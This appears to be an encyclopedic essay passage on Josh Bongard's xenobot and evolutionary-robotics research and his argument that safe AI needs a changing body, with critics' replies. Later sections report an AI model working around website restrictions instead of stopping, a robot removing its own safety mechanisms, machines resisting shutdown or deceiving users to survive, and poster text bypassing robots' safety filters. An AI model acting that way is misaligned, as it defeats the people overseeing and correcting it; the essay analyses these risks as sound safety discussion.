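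This works against critics who think of machines as clockwork, but some objections don't depend on that idea. *The Organism as a System*, a 2026 defense of the opposing view, stresses that an organism constantly breaks down and rebuilds its own material, and survives only while it does so. Better software doesn't give a robot that property. Xenobots have it, but they inherited it from the frog, and their designers only arranged the tissue. They are good evidence that engineers can design with living material, but much weaker evidence that living things in general are machines.

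### Xenobots since 2025

Recent studies have looked more at what happens inside xenobots than at what they can be made to do. Several use "basal" xenobots, which nobody has sculpted or combined with other tissue, and which Blackiston thought should keep their older name. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics* (Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compared gene activity in these xenobots with that in frog embryos and found that it had changed, although the researchers had not altered the cells' DNA. This gives Levin's side of the argument some support, since the freed tissue is more than embryonic skin in a different place. Levin's group did the study without Bongard.

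Bongard took part in a study of information flow that appeared in October 2025. In *Identification of brain-like complex information architectures in embryonic tissue of Xenopus laevis*, Varley, Pai and colleagues (2025) used multivariate information theory, which measures how much the activity of one or more parts of a system reveals about the activity of others. Neuroscientists use many of these measures on brains, where the values change with a person's mental state, behavior or illness. Varley and colleagues found the same patterns of coordination in basal xenobots, which have no neurons. In a post announcing the paper, Bongard (2025) wrote that the flows of information in a xenobot "resemble flows of information observed in adult human brains".

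The resemblance is statistical. It shows that tissue without neurons can coordinate its activity in brain-like patterns, but not that the patterns serve the same function in a xenobot as in a brain. They could be a by-product of cells signaling to their neighbors. If so, the finding would be stronger evidence that the measures apply broadly than that frog skin has any intelligence.

Researchers at Tufts have since added neurons. Tufts University's *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System* describes "neurobots", xenobot-like bodies in which nerve cells formed simple, electrically active networks. Neurobots tended to be larger and longer than similar bodies without neurons. They also sat still less often and were more likely to swim in complex, repeating patterns than in plain circles or straight lines. Some of the difference in movement may come from their shape, since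 a longer body can swim differently even without nerves.

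## Why does Bongard think that safe AI needs a body?

Bongard has spent most of his career showing that a suitable body makes a robot easier to control. Since 2023 he has also argued in public that AI is unsafe without a body. In his earlier comments on AI, he attributed the danger to something else.

### What he has said since 2011

In October 2011 Bongard told Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, that human-level machines were possible but would be "a long time coming". He expected to see simple, animal-like robots repairing roads first. He considered a machine intelligent if it did something that looked intelligent. He also thought that robots could become self-aware in a literal sense, by knowing where their bodies end and what those bodies can do. He suggested that this kind of self-awareness might even explain empathy.

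He discussed the danger of thinking machines in *Manipulators and Manipulanda* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge that is mostly about how bodies shape thought. People learn to manipulate objects and may build on that experience when they learn to manipulate other people, so a robot with thousands of hands might think about people very differently. He wrote that machines must act to think, and need bodies to act. He also wrote that the danger of thinking machines "will correlate exactly with how much leeway we give them" in fulfilling their goals, but he did not link that danger to whether they have bodies.

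Bongard gave three examples. A machine told to pull broken widgets off a conveyor belt "the best way possible" would be useful and dull, and would probably destroy more jobs than it created. A machine told to educate a displaced worker the best way possible would create jobs. A machine told to survive, reproduce and improve the best way possible would teach people the most about other ways of thinking, but would probably leave them very little time to learn. He expected researchers to discover how to build all three.

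The examples don't quite fit his rule. All three instructions contain the phrase "the best way possible", so each machine is equally free to choose its methods. The third instruction is more dangerous because of its goal.

In 2019 Bongard and 22 co-authors, led by the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, published *Machine behaviour* in *Nature*. They proposed a field that would study AI systems much as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings. They borrowed four questions from the biologist Niko Tinbergen: what mechanism produces a behavior, how it develops, what function it serves and how it evolved. They wanted researchers to ask these questions about single machines, groups of machines, and machines mixed with people. The proposal covers trading and news-ranking algorithms as well as robots, so researchers could use it to look for dangerous behavior in systems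 with or without bodies.

Bongard made his strongest claim in an April 2023 New York Times article, which Jordan News reprinted as *Can intelligence be separated from the body?* He called the body "the foundation for intelligent and cautious action" and said that, as far as he could see, this was "the only path to safe AI". An open letter had just called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Bongard was also worried about the technology, but thought the letter could cause uninformed alarmism.

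In December 2023 he argued in New Scientist's *We need to bring AI into contact with the real world* that AI may need to interact with the physical world to reach its full potential. He returned to safety in Farsight's *embodying artificial intelligence*, from about 2024, where he said that AI without a body is unsafe because it has no "skin in the game", and that a machine that doesn't realize it may be at risk is dangerous. In 2024 he also gave a keynote at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. Its abstract, *The Tip and the Iceberg*, adds that a safe machine needs a body that changes.

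Bongard does not take a position on a particular AI law in any of these statements. He comes closest to policy when he criticizes the pause letter and when he tells Farsight that he favors "the breakneck development" of embodied AI, because people have to see how frightening it is before they can put the right checks in place.

### The argument in steps

Bongard has made the argument in pieces, for different audiences. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

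1. A machine learns about cause and effect, and about its own limits, by acting on the world and observing the result.
2. A machine that doesn't know it can fail or come to harm will not be cautious, which makes it dangerous.
3. A machine whose own body changes a great deal becomes better at handling changes from outside, such as a new task or an attempt to fool it.
4. Safe AI therefore needs a body, and the body has to change.
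5. Developers should start with simple robots and give them more limbs and tools only as they show that they can act safely.

For this reason, Bongard isn't satisfied with putting a language model in a robot. The New York Times article described Moxie, a toddler-sized companion robot for children. Moxie's software turns a child's speech into text and passes it to a language model, which produces a reply and a matching movement. Google's PaLM-E combined a language model with camera images and information about the robot's position, and could open a drawer and pick up a bag of chips. "Slapping a body onto a brain, that's not embodied intelligence," Bongard said in Jordan News. The language model in such a robot did most of its learning from text, before it had a body. Bongard wants a machine that learns by pushing against the world and observing how the world pushes back.

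Even a robot that learns this way usually has a fixed body, which is why Bongard told the CVPR audience that embodiment "is about change". A human grows from one cell into about 36 trillion. He argues that after so much internal change, external change such as learning to read or drive is easy by comparison. He calls this preparation "morphological pre-training". But most of the roughly 45 doublings between one cell and 36 trillion happen before birth, so it's unclear how much a brain could learn from them.

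Step 5 doesn't depend on the other four. A company could also withhold internet access from a chatbot until the chatbot had behaved safely without it. Limbs and tools are also forms of leeway, so this step keeps something of Bongard's 2015 view. The step is harder to reconcile with breakneck development, since developers in a hurry are the least willing to wait until a robot has shown that it's safe. Bongard may mean that the field should move fast while developers add limbs to each robot slowly, but he hasn't explained how the safety tests would keep up.

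### The experiment with growing robots

The main experimental support for step 3 comes from *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior* (2011), which is much older than the term "morphological pre-training". Bongard evolved neural-network controllers for simulated robots with four or six legs and a motorized spine. Each robot had to reach a light 20 meters away in a fixed time. The light was straight ahead in the easiest version and 45 degrees to the left in the hardest, so there the robot had to turn without falling over.

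The search had four phases. In the first, each robot began its trial without legs, like an eel, and grew them as it moved, standing fully upright only at the end. Once a controller reached the light, the second phase began, and the algorithm moved the whole population of controllers into robots that finished growing two-thirds of the way through the trial. In the third phase, the robots finished growing one-third of the way through, and in the fourth they had full legs from the start.

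Bongard compared this method with four others. All five ended with the same task, finding a controller for an ordinary upright robot.

| Method | Change during a robot's trial | Change from phase to phase |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed body | None | None |
| Tilting legs, between phases only | None | Legs start out flat and become more vertical |
| Tilting legs, during trials | Legs tilt from flat to vertical | The tilting finishes earlier |
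| Growing legs, between phases only | None | Legs appear and lengthen |
| Growing legs, during trials (the full method) | Legs grow from nothing | The growth finishes earlier |

He ran each method 100 times for every combination of robot and light position, or 5,000 runs in all. A run began with 400 random controllers and stopped when an upright robot reached the light or after 30 hours of computing. Bongard measured speed by the number of controllers the search had to test. With six legs, the full method was significantly faster than the fixed body at all five light positions. With four legs, the advantage was significant only at the hardest position.

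The search took longer than with a fixed body when legs grew only between phases, because each new phase put the controllers into a body they had never moved. In the full method, the controllers had already worked through every stage of growth in the first phase, and later phases only required them to stay upright for longer. Bongard checked this explanation with other growth schedules. A schedule that included the adult body in the first phase also sped up the search, while one that kept the robots legless throughout that phase did poorly.

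To test robustness, Bongard ran each successful controller for the upright robot another 100 times while nudging the robot at random, and measured how much performance it lost. Controllers that had evolved in growing bodies lost less. He conjectured that because their ancestors' bodies had changed, these controllers had evolved to cope with many different relationships between movement and sensation, including those the nudges produced.

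In *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart—Like Animals*, MacIver (2011) thought it was fairly clear why the robots learned faster, but less clear why they were robust. He suggested that a robot whose leg was knocked could fall back on the spine movements its legless ancestors had used. Bongard did observe that these robots relied more on their spines than robots evolved in fixed bodies did.

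MacIver also pointed out that the changes in body shape were pre-programmed, and only the controllers evolved. Later that year, Bongard told Seven Days about snake-like robots that "eventually evolved legs" without anyone asking for them. If he meant this experiment, his description obscured this distinction.

Later studies found that bodily change helps only under some conditions. In *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2018), Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard worked with robots whose bodies developed during their lifetimes. Evolution could prolong a good but brief stage of development, provided that changing one trait didn't disrupt the rest of the behavior. This worked for robots that rolled, because their bodies tolerated many patterns of control, but not for robots that trotted, because body and controller depended too closely on each other. *Environmental Regulation Using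 Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* describes two further studies by Kriegman and colleagues in which bodies changed in response to their surroundings. Evolvability improved in only one.

### From robust walking to safety

The 2011 experiment is good evidence that changing a robot's body over time can make its walking controller more robust, but it has little bearing on whether a machine's goals are acceptable. A robot that keeps heading for the light when nudged would do so just as reliably if a person stood in the way. Robustness also makes a machine with a harmful goal harder to stop.

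Bongard has hinted at a link between bodies and goals. After his 2011 remark about empathy, he asked in 2015 whether robots made of detachable modules might empathize more strongly with machines, and perhaps even people, that they could physically join. He had no experiment to support the idea.

The experiment is also weak support for what Bongard told the CVPR audience about adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. He called it "laughably easy" to fool the best systems this way and blamed their lack of embodiment. But his 2011 test used random nudges, whereas an attacker looks for a push that will topple the robot. A robot can do well on average against random pushes and still be vulnerable to a specific one. The keynote abstract mentions soft and biological robots capable of morphological pre-training, but gives no results against an attacker.

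AI systems are still easy to fool, and having a body hasn't protected them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of robots and other physical AI, describe trials in which text on posters and bags bypassed the language-based safety mechanisms of real robots. The attacks worked in different lighting and from different distances and angles. Each additional sense, such as touch, gives an attacker another way to fool the system.

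Bongard could fairly reply that these robots are just language models with bodies attached, but his safety claim would then depend on machines that haven't yet been shown to resist such attacks. He doesn't claim that today's robots are reliable. In *Embodied Natural Intelligence VS Embodied AI*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Ziyaee, Levin and Bongard discussed why robots remain so brittle compared with animals, which can treat tools as extensions of their bodies.

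### How a body can add danger

Alt and colleagues also give reasons to think that bodies make AI more dangerous. Physical harm is often irreversible. A robot that can reach its own hardware might remove its safety mechanisms. Developers can roll back a model on a server, but shutting down a fleet of robots may mean going to warehouses, hospitals and people's homes. Alt and colleagues take seriously the idea that a body speeds up the learning of general abilities. Bongard counts this in favor of bodies, but it adds to their concern because a more capable machine can do more damage.

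Bongard's advice to add limbs and tools gradually is a partial answer, since a weak robot can do only limited harm while people learn how it behaves. He also told Farsight that it's good for robots to unsettle people. A dangerous robot is at least easy to recognize, which may not be true of a dangerous program.

His phrase "skin in the game" raises a harder problem. A machine can know that it is breakable without minding if it breaks, and then the knowledge gives it no reason of its own to be careful. If it does mind, it has a reason to protect itself, including from people who want to switch it off. That makes it similar to the machine told to survive, reproduce and improve, which Bongard considered the most dangerous in 2015. For his argument to work, a machine must be careful with itself and others and still accept being shut down, but experiencing its own fragility can at most make it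 careful with itself.

### What AI can already do without a body

Bongard's 2015 claim that machines need bodies to act has not held up well. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on mostly software tasks. By Bongard's 2011 behavioral standard, these models are intelligent.

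Chris Danforth, a mathematician at Vermont, argues in UVM Magazine's *How Smart is AI?* (2026) that AI can't be smart because it can't feel. Bongard can't easily make the same argument, because he has long held that behaving intelligently is enough to count as intelligent.

His better reply is that a model that writes software runs its program, sees it fail and tries again, so in a sense it also pushes against a world that pushes back. But that would mean the feedback matters and the physical body may not. Andrew Philippides, a professor of biorobotics at Sussex, where Bongard took his master's degree, similarly said in Farsight that a machine can be situated, meaning that it is in an environment and aware of it, without its body being important.

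Bongard's point about leeway also applies to software agents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases support the first half of Bongard's argument, that a machine can be capable without respecting its limits. They also complicate his 2015 rule, because a model that gets around restrictions has more leeway than anyone gave it. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, which reduced Claude's leeway.

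### A different account of embodiment

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people close to Bongard. In *Glamour muscles* (2023), Shawn Beaulieu, then at Vermont, and Kriegman, Bongard's former student, argue that having a body and moving it around do not make a system embodied. They grant that a robot may learn faster because it chooses what to look at and touch. But they say that a program with enough of the right data could learn the same things, and that the robot's engineers have still decided in advance what it can sense and do. A robot with light sensors, for example, will never turn them into smoke detectors. Beaulieu and Kriegman cite Bongard's 2011 experiment as one of several cases in which a system can change only what its designers allow it to.

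In their view, an embodied system continually renegotiates what its body is for, how it is built and whether it holds together, at the risk of being destroyed. A program that can't move might therefore be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. A phone may flash a warning when its battery is low, but running out of power has no real consequences for it, because it works perfectly well once recharged. The same is true of most robots, which engineers can switch off, repair and restart.

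As a model for something better, they point to devices that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. Pask grew metal threads in a solution by passing current through it, and supplied energy only to the parts whose output responded to sound. Those parts kept growing, and the device developed a sound sensor that nobody had designed.

Beaulieu and Kriegman would apply the same principle to AI safety. A machine acting on people's behalf would lose its powers if they came to dislike its decisions, and would regain them only when it could show that its decisions would be acceptable. This ties the machine's survival to its users' interests, but it also gives the machine a motive to survive. A capable machine might find it easier to deceive its users or secure its own energy supply than to satisfy them.

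In his CVPR abstract, written a year later, Bongard agrees with them that a body alone is not enough, but he keeps the physical body at the center and asks only that it change. This complicates his own safety plan, in which developers are supposed to watch a robot behave safely and then give it more arms, legs and tools. The more its body changes, the less its past behavior reveals about what it will do next. The machines that Beaulieu and Kriegman want, which would grow unplanned senses, would be the hardest to test this way.
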